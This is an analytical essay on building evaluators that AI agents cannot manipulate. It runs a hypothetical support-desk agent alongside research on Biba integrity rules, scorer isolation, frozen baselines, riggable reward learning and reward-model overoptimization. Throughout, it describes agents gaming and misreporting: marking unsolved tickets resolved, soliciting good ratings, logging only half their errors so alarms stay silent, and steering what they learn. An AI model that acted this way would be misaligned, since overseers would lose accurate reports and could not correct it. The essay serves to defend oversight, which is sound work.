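The satisfaction score and the number of repeat contacts both depend on which tickets the agent closes, so high satisfaction and few repeat contacts don't independently confirm each other. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes raising the authority of a low-trust record only when at least two independent sources corroborate it, with independence based on separate authenticated channels or administrative domains. Two systems on the support desk could meet that standard and still give the same wrong impression,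 so the operator also has to check whether their records have a common cause.

To repair the survey, the system can draw a random sample from all tickets customers opened and contact those customers a week later, whether or not their ticket is closed. This brings the expected result back to 62%. With 200 answers, sampling gives a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so the survey would often miss a real improvement of 3 points.

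Even if customers are invited at random, those who reply may not be a random sample. If half of the satisfied customers reply but only a quarter of the dissatisfied ones do, the result rises to about 77%. The agent could widen this gap by reminding only happy customers to answer, and it could also plead for a good rating. *PerMIT* (2026), another design for protecting agents' memory, acknowledges that what a system displays can steer what the user types next, even though the system then treats that text as trusted input.

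### Biba's rule against reading less trusted data

Computer security has a precedent for this audit. In 1977, Kenneth Biba worked out rules for protecting information from improper changes in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Each process and each record has an integrity level, which reflects how far people can trust it. Biba's strict policy has three rules:

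- A process may read a record only if the record's level is at least as high as its own.
- A process may change a record only if the record's level is no higher than its own.
- A process may call on another process only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

The third rule covers writes made on request. Biba treats a request as a kind of modification because the request changes the state of the process that receives it.

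The rules also cover influence through several records. Biba defines a transfer path as a chain in which each process reads one record and then changes the next. If *i* stands for the integrity level, every link in the chain satisfies

*i*(next record) ≤ *i*(process) ≤ *i*(previous record).

The last record in the chain therefore can't have a higher level than the first. If the agent's notes have a low level, a summary of them can't have a high one, however many processes handle the text in between.

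The support desk can't follow this policy fully. If the agent has level 1 and the evaluator and payment system have level 2, the evaluator may not read the agent's replies to customers, and the agent may not request a refund. The agent couldn't do part of its job, and the evaluator couldn't inspect much of the rest. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a model that reviews scientific papers. The model has to read a paper to judge it, but the paper may contain text meant to sway the verdict. The proposed standard, that the verdict should depend only on the paper's relevant content, is reasonable, but it doesn't give the reviewer a way to separate that content from the rest.

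Biba acknowledged that the strict policy makes many records unreadable, and his report describes two looser policies. Under one, the low-water-mark policy, a process may read less trusted data, but its own level then drops to the level of that data. An evaluator that read the agent's notes could then give only a level-1 score, which would be no more trustworthy than the agent's own claims.

Under the ring policy, levels stay fixed and a process may read anything, but it can't change records more trusted than itself. Lecture slides from Purdue University explain that this policy trusts processes to handle their inputs correctly, and Biba likewise leaves validation to the process. MITRE's report describes a mechanism for handling requests in the Multics operating system, which lets a less privileged program call a more privileged one through controlled entry points. On the support desk, a refund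 tool that checks each request against the order would serve the same purpose.

### Measuring untrusted work

The ring policy is the closest of the three to what an evaluator needs. The evaluator can treat the agent's work as untrusted data and measure it with a process that the agent doesn't control. For a locked account, the evaluator would read the login service's log instead of the agent's message to the customer. Park and Choi's signup count was a measurement of this kind. On the support desk, the operator could replace the six inputs as follows:

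| Old input | Replacement | What the agent might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket status | a check suited to the problem, such as a login after a lockout | exploit a tool that lets it log in as the customer |
| Closing time | time from the customer's first message to the first successful check | cause a brief success that doesn't last |
| Customer survey | random sample of all tickets, a week after opening | influence the customer's answers |
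| Refund ledger | ledger entry that matches the order record | pay a refund to a customer who should have received a repair |
| Summary of notes | none | nothing that affects the score |
| Repeat contacts | customers still writing after a week, counted where email arrives | discourage customers from writing |

Zhao argues that a claim about an agent should specify the policy it concerns, the actions it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. The last item matters at the support desk because the agent writes the ticket statuses. If it marks every ticket "resolved", the status table is the same whether it solved 60 tickets or 100, so no rule based only on that table can distinguish the two cases. A digital signature can reveal later changes to the table but not entries that were false when written.

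Zhao cites a test of this difference by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. The log was a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one so that later edits are detectable. The chain revealed none of the 28 faults, whereas a log kept outside the harness revealed all of them. The test was small and used planted faults, but the result makes sense because a hash chain protects an entry only after the harness has written it.

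Some developers have built rules of this kind into their software. Ahamie's *Sensor isolation*, a documentation page for a toolkit that records agents' outcomes, requires every outcome to come from a system that the agent can't write to. A guard function checks the source before the toolkit stores the outcome, and the toolkit raises an error if the source breaks the rule. The rule would exclude the ticket status, but because it concerns only write access, it would accept the survey of closed tickets if the agent had no access to the survey tool. The operator also supplies the guard function, which can be only as good as the operator's knowledge of the agent's permissions.

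The Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes training tasks in which an agent updates records across several business services. The grader checks the delivered files, the final state of the services and a record of the agent's actions instead of relying on the agent's claim of completion alone. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) similarly compares snapshots of the environment from before and after each run. As described, neither design includes a comparison with a grader that trusts the agent's reports, so we know that people can build such evaluators but not how much cheating they prevent.

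Zheng and colleagues come closer to measuring the benefit. They took 178 benchmark tasks with known exploits and worked out which exploits each of six isolation measures would have blocked by itself. Running the scorer in a separate environment was the most effective. It would have removed the exploits in 82–95% of the tasks affected by each of four kinds of fault: the agent could see hidden material, alter the scorer's files, pass undeclared files into the scoring or supply the score itself. They didn't rerun the agents, which might have found other exploits.

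None of the six measures removed faults in which the scorer treated a crash as a success or accepted evidence that didn't mean what the designers intended. The survey of closed tickets is arguably an example of the second kind of fault. Even if the survey tool runs on a separate computer and stores every answer correctly, the answers don't represent all customers, because the survey covers only closed tickets.

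Operators can test their own evaluator with cases whose outcomes they know, although such tests can reveal only the faults that somebody has thought to plant. The Accio Team runs attempts that skip a required update, change the wrong record or repeat a write, and checks that they get lower grades. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for evaluating agents that use computers, tests its evaluator with both valid and deliberately corrupted evidence. On the support desk, the operator could create test customers whose accounts stay locked, mark their tickets "resolved", and see whether the score rises.

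### What the restriction costs

An evaluator that reads only system-owned state can't judge some tickets. A login log can show whether a lockout was fixed, but when a customer asks for advice, there may be no record of whether the advice worked. Suppose independent records confirm that 45 of 100 tickets were solved and 25 were not, but there are no such records for the other 30. The evaluator can conclude only that the agent solved between 45% and 75% of the tickets. Zhao would call the remaining 30 undecidable and name the missing record. Counting them all as failures would punish the agent for the desk's poor records, and counting them all as successes would encourage it to leave no evidence.

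The operator also can no longer base the score on the agent's own explanations. Staff can still read these notes to learn why a ticket was difficult or to choose extra tickets to inspect. But they should calculate the score from a separate random sample, because otherwise the notes would influence which tickets count.

The ticket status changes immediately, but the independent records (the new survey and the count of repeat contacts) each take a week. A developer who changes the agent every day can't wait for both before the next change. The desk could use the status as an early warning and wait for the independent records before deciding which version to keep. But if developers discard versions early because of low status figures, they will still favour agents that mark more tickets "resolved".

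The engineering can be extensive. BenchShield added about 34,000 lines of code to an existing evaluation system, and its full check, including review by language models, costs $5–10 per run. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes keeping the log store and signing key outside the agent's tools, but notes that a recorder captures only the calls that reach it. If the agent can phone customers through a separate service, a log of its emails will miss those conversations.

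Labelling data by its source doesn't remove the need for this work. *Kairos* (2026), a security monitor for agents, treats tracking individual values through a language model as an open problem. The alternative is to label the model's whole context, which taints much of its output. The support desk would then have to treat a whole reply as untrusted, even if the agent copied the refund amount correctly from the order record.

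Keeping more evidence also means storing more personal data. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) recommends limiting tamper-evident storage to the records that a verdict depends on. For a lockout, the evaluator needs a record of whether the customer logged in, but not of what they did afterwards.

Some repairs take much more work than others. Checking every type of problem independently could require connections to several other systems. Sending surveys to a random sample of all tickets may only require changing the survey tool's settings, and in this example it corrects a 28-point error.

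## A drifting error alarm: freezing the evaluator for each release

Suppose the support desk checks a random sample of the agent's replies each week and counts how many contain an error. An alarm sounds when the week's error rate is more than 3 percentage points above the average of the previous four weeks. The rate has long been steady at 5%, but now it rises by one point a week:

| Week | Error rate | Average of previous four weeks | Gap to that average | Gap to a fixed 5% |
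|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7% | 5.25% | 1.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 8% | 5.75% | 2.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 9% | 6.5% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 10% | 7.5% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 25% | 22.5% | 2.5 | 20 |

The gap between the error rate and its moving average never exceeds 2.5 points, so the alarm stays silent even when a quarter of the replies contain errors. An alarm with a baseline frozen at 5% sounds in week four, when the error rate reaches 9%. If the error rate rises by *g* points a week, the gap settles at 2.5*g*, so the alarm with the moving baseline misses any steady rise of up to 1.2 points a week.

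The moving alarm also soon treats a sudden deterioration as normal. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 10% and stays there, the alarm sounds for two weeks and then stops, because the average has reached 7.5%. The frozen alarm keeps sounding, which is a nuisance if the cause is harmless, such as a new product that brings harder questions. But its baseline changes only when a person has investigated and decided to reset it, rather than automatically every week.

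In the notation score = *E*(*r*(*w*)), the alarm's baseline is part of *E*, and the agent's recent work determines it. The operator has therefore built an evaluator that the agent changes simply by working, even though nobody has rewritten the alarm or falsified an error count.

### Reward models and judges that learn from the agent

Developers often train reward models in a similar loop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model trains on the reward model's scores. In iterative RLHF, developers repeat the cycle and retrain the reward model on comparisons of the language model's newest answers, so those answers affect how the reward model scores later ones.

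Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) derive this effect mathematically in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. An answer contributes its current score plus a "steering" term for its influence on future scores, but standard training omits the steering term. They warn that the language model may then exploit the reward model's blind spots, and that retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce the same errors.

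Their remedy is to put an approximation of the missing term back. In the simplest case, where each answer gets a score on its own, the corrected reward is

r − γ(r − U)‖∇r‖².

Here r is the reward model's score, U is the answer's true value, ‖∇r‖² measures how much training on the answer would change its score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ‖∇r‖² is 0.8. An answer with a score of 8 and a true value of 5 gets a corrected score of 8 − 0.8 × 3 = 5.6. An answer with a score of 6 and a true value of 7 gets 6.8. The correction therefore ranks the second answer above the first, reversing the order used in standard training.

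Foresight helps here because the language model can't influence the labels. An overrated answer will get a poor label, and retraining will lower its score, so an agent that anticipates this gains less from giving one. But an agent that plans around changes to its reward function can have a reason to manipulate them. If it could mislead the people who give the labels, the same foresight might encourage it to do so.

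Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on a small Llama model over 500 rounds, with a frozen language model in place of human raters. On 817 questions, a judge compared the corrected models' answers with those from standard iterative training. One version won 63.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but it used the simulated rater's true preferences to select answers for training. A more practical version, which estimates the error from changes in the reward model's predictions, won 54.6%, with 374 ties. Neither was compared with a frozen reward model, so the test doesn't show whether freezing would have worked better.

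Retraining doesn't always end in collapse. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier methods of updating both models together "tank" after a certain amount of training. A small change to the update rule avoided this, and the resulting method did better than offline RLHF, which collects no new comparisons during training.

An operator can create the same loop without training a model. Suppose a judge's prompt includes last month's five highest-rated replies as examples of good work. If the judge slightly overrates long apologies, the examples will contain more of them each month, which may lead the judge to overrate them even more the next month.

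### When an agent can choose what it learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child with that goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 to a child with the other. The child's influence depends on what the parents would say:

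| What the parents would say | What the child can do by choosing a parent | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | find out which world it lives in | uninfluenceable |
| Each "banker" or "doctor", independently and with equal probability | change the answer, but not in a predictable direction | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | choose its own goal | riggable |

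A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not change. It is unriggable if the agent's choices don't change the reward function it should expect to learn. Formally, the average

Σ P(h | π) · e(h)

over all complete histories h must be the same for every policy π, from any point in the process onwards. Here e(h) is the average reward function that the agent would learn from history h. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the second row shows that the reverse can fail.

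Even an unriggable process allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides which side the agent plays at chess, and the agent earns reward if that side wins. Before the flip, it can press a switch so that it earns reward if the other side wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one the agent is rewarded for, so the process is unriggable. But the agent presses the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

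Riggable processes can make an agent act against every goal it might have. If the child in the last row loses 1 point for asking the mother, whatever its goal, it still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. But asking the father would score higher by either fixed standard, with 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor.

An agent may also refuse to learn. Armstrong and colleagues built a gridworld with two parents, a pile of money as the banker's goal and a stethoscope as the doctor's. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. In one version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor". Until it asks, it counts each goal as half right, so it values going straight to the money at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asked, it would earn less than 1. The trained agent avoids both parents and takes the money, which is worth −0.1 by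 the correct standard.

If a support desk retrains a judge on labels from two reviewers, an agent that can choose between them can send its work to the more lenient one. Assigning reviewers at random removes that choice. If the desk also adopts a stricter rubric only after an agent requests a review, the agent may score better by never requesting one.

### Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions

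An envelope holding an agent's reward function illustrates the remedies. An agent can't change its goal if it has to follow a reward function that somebody sealed in the envelope an hour ago, but it can write the goal itself if it has to follow whatever the envelope contains an hour from now. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a third instruction: follow the reward function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but this doesn't change the reward function it has to follow.

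The third instruction describes a counterfactual reward function. To build one, the designer chooses a harmless default policy, and the agent works out the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. In the gridworld, the default is to walk to the mother, so the mother's answer counts even if the agent never visits her. When both parents would say "doctor", this agent goes straight to the stethoscope and earns 0.9.

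Everitt and colleagues describe another design, direct learning, in which the agent treats the user's real preferences as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about them. If the agent knows it has corrupted some feedback, it learns nothing new about the preferences from that feedback, so it gains nothing by corrupting it. But the designer has to specify how feedback relates to preferences, because the agent never observes the preferences and so can't learn this relationship from experience. If the specification is wrong, the agent may believe corrupted feedback or ignore a valid correction.

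A counterfactual agent doesn't need that specification, but it must predict what people would have done in a situation that never occurred. It may also ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made in that situation. Under either design, the agent may still go too far in seeking information, for example by interrogating the user.

Freezing an evaluator is like sealing the envelope in advance. It is a cruder method, but unlike these two designs and current-RF optimization, it requires no control over how the agent plans. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Freezing the evaluator for each release limits modification to the time between releases. The agent may still influence the next version if the operator corrects the evaluator using examples the agent selected, so the operator should choose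 the examples independently.

### What a freeze has to cover

A lock on the scoring script stops the agent from editing it during a run, whereas a release freeze also binds the operator and covers everything that can change a score:

| Part of the evaluator | How it might change unnoticed | What to fix and record |
|---|---|---|
| Code and software libraries | an automatic update changes how the program reads dates | exact versions and file fingerprints |
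| Judge's prompt | someone adds recent replies as examples | the complete text |
| Judge model | the provider replaces the model behind the same name | a dated version, or a private copy of the model |
| Settings | a default for randomness or answer length changes | every value, including defaults |
| Thresholds and baselines | a program recalculates them each week | the numbers and the data behind them |
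| Selection of records | a database query starts to exclude open tickets | the query and the sampling rule |
| Missing or broken records | a failed check starts to count as a pass | a written rule for each case |

The judge model has to stay stable for a whole release, and it is the hardest part to freeze if another company hosts it. The operator can keep the prompt and settings unchanged, but the provider may update the model or the software that runs it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks how long a task AI agents can complete, mentions a similar difficulty with the models being tested. Before METR tests an open model, it has to find a provider that runs the model stably and correctly.

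The operator has the most control when running a downloadable model on its own computers. Otherwise, the operator can choose a dated version, if the provider offers one, and keep a control set of, say, 200 old replies with their original verdicts. The operator sends this set to the judge at regular intervals. If the judge usually reverses 4 of the 200 verdicts because of randomness but reverses 30 this week, something has probably changed. The agent must not see the set. The operator also must not update it with new replies, because it would then drift like the alarm's baseline.

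A control set can detect a change but can't undo it. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the operator has to end the release early and issue a new version of the evaluator. The set may also miss changes that affect only new kinds of reply.

### From one release to the next

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. **Fix.** Before scoring the first agent, the operator freezes every part of the evaluator, gives it a version number and removes the agent's access to it.
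2. **Record.** The operator stores the evaluator's files and settings, the control set's verdicts, the agent's outputs and a copy of the records that the evaluator reads.
3. **Score.** The evaluator scores every agent in the release under the same rules. If staff find a fault, they write it down and leave the evaluator unchanged. If the fault is too serious to tolerate, they stop the release.
4. **Correct.** Between releases, the operator repairs the faults and tests the new version on cases with known outcomes.
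5. **Rescore.** The new version scores the stored outputs of earlier agents, and the operator publishes these scores next to the old ones.

The last step shows whether a higher score comes from a better agent or a different evaluator. Suppose the desk changes both at once:

| Agent | Evaluator version 1 | Evaluator version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 70% | 76% |
| New agent | – | 78% |

Without rescoring, the desk would credit the new agent with the full 8-point rise from 70% to 78%, even though the evaluator accounts for 6 of those points. Stored outputs are enough for rescoring only if they contain everything the new version of the evaluator reads. If the correction changes the questions, the old agent has to answer them again, which may be impossible if its model is no longer available.

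A release process also needs a rule for accepting a new agent. If the rule allows each agent to score up to 1 point lower than the one before, ten releases can lose 10 points, much as the moving alarm overlooked a gradual rise. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a stricter rule for agents that rewrite their own programs. It compares a new agent's gains on tasks the old one failed with its possible losses on tasks the old one completed. If Z is the old agent's failure rate, L the contribution of the failed tasks to the average reward, and δ the largest average change allowed on the others, then

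gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ.

With Z = 30%, an average improvement of 20 points on the failed tasks gives L = 6 points. If δ is 5 points, the other tasks can reduce this by at most 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points, which leaves a gain of at least 2.5 points. The full rule also subtracts an allowance for measurement error. Cai and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the guaranteed gains add up over successive releases if the reward and the mix of tasks stay fixed.

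Their method also shows that some parts should be updated eventually. Once the operator adopts a new agent, that agent becomes the reference for the next comparison, so the operator has to collect new data on which tasks it completes and fails. The scoring rule stays the same. The desk can also keep its original 5% baseline to see how far it has moved since the first release.

### A frozen evaluator is a fixed target

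The main argument against freezing the evaluator is that an agent can keep exploiting the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect with models from the GPT-3 family. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimized a language model against one of them at a time, and tracked the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem.

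One form of optimization was best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. More precisely, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α describes the early gain and β the later loss. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when the reward model picks from about 150 answers, and falls to 0.75 when it picks from about 22,000. A developer who tries 150 agents and keeps the one with the highest score is making a similar selection, so an evaluator can lose its value even if no agent trains on it.

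For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found R = d(α − β log d). They then used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model periodically. Dividing the same total distance d into k equal stages, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by

βd log k.

By this estimate, going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage, which the researchers didn't test. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

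Newer papers support updating the reward model during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the problem to training the reward model on the original language model's answers, then using it to score the different answers the language model gives as it trains. Updating the reward model to suit the current answers gave a higher final reward without new data, while standard training stagnated. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) argues that most methods let the language model keep exploiting the same weaknesses, and its method makes small updates to the reward model throughout training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that earlier research often took the reward model as given and didn't examine how far a certain amount of preference data allows the language model to move.

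These results are a good reason to update the reward model that an agent trains on, but they don't require the desk to change the evaluator it uses to compare releases. A developer can update the reward model as often as necessary and keep the evaluator frozen, provided that the evaluator supplies no training reward and the developer doesn't use it to choose among hundreds of candidates. Even then, repeated use will gradually favour agents that benefit from the evaluator's faults, so each new version of the evaluator should include some fresh tasks.

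### Two corrections from 2026

Freezing also preserves mistakes that have nothing to do with an agent. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model is expected to complete half the time. If h is the horizon and t the length of a task, the estimated chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly success becomes less likely on longer tasks. METR (2026) explains in a note of 20 March that the fitting program had mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β. This made all the curves too shallow, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. The correction of 3 March reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

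Using the same version for every model did not make the comparison fair, because the mistake exaggerated the difference between weak and strong models. The mistake was in the analysis, so METR could fix it by fitting new curves to its existing results, without running the models again.

METR lists the March correction with its date and distinguishes two versions of the measure. It had introduced version 1.1 in January, when it expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The figures kept the label 1.1 after the correction, although under the release procedure they should have received a new number. Anyone who quotes a 1.1 figure now has to say whether it dates from before or after the correction.

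Under the corrected formula, better performance on easy tasks can still lower a model's horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR calculated that if the model had succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have been 9 hours, because the curve would have been steeper and reached its halfway point at a shorter task. METR regards its choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than such details. An operator who finds a fault like this can record it during the release and decide afterwards whether to change the formula.

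The fault in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was in the problems themselves. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. It promised new scores after people had checked the findings. The corrected set appeared on 12 June, this time with its own version label, v2. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the full set.

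Suppose 30 of 100 problems have wrong reference answers. A model that could solve 60% of the problems would get credit for about 42. After a correction it would score 60%, although the model had not improved. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said that v2 "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". Measuring such an increase requires v2 scores for older models as well. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest that reproduces Epoch's posts, Epoch added v2 scores for a selection of notable models. Scores rose, but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The old version was therefore almost as good as v2 for identifying the best model, but it was seriously misleading about how many problems a model could solve.

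### Live data in a frozen evaluator

A frozen alarm still reads new data every week, so the agent can mislead it just as it misled the ticket counter. Suppose the support desk stops sampling replies to save money and counts the errors that the agent logs instead. True errors rise by one point a week as before, but from week one the agent logs only half of them. In week four the four possible alarms give these results:

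| Baseline | Who records the errors | Recorded error rate | Gap | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | independent reviewers | 9% | 2.5 | silent |
| Frozen at 5% | independent reviewers | 9% | 4 | sounds |
| Moving average | the agent | 4.5% | about 0.6 | silent |
| Frozen at 5% | the agent | 4.5% | −0.5 | silent |

With the agent's log, the frozen alarm reports that errors have fallen slightly, although they have risen to 9%.

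METR's curve-fitting program has the same limitation, because it receives a record of successes and failures that doesn't show whether a success was genuine. METR therefore uses language models, keyword searches and staff to check the runs for signs of reward hacking before analysing them. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct any wrong scores. Because the review corrects the program's input, it would be just as necessary if the formula were perfect.

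Live data can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. If a new product brings harder questions, the frozen alarm may sound even though the agent is working as well as before. Cai and colleagues account for this by subtracting the change in task mix from the gains they can guarantee. The support desk's operator can run the previous agent on a copy of this month's tickets and have the same reviewers check its replies. If the previous agent's error rate has risen too, the harder tickets are probably part of the cause.
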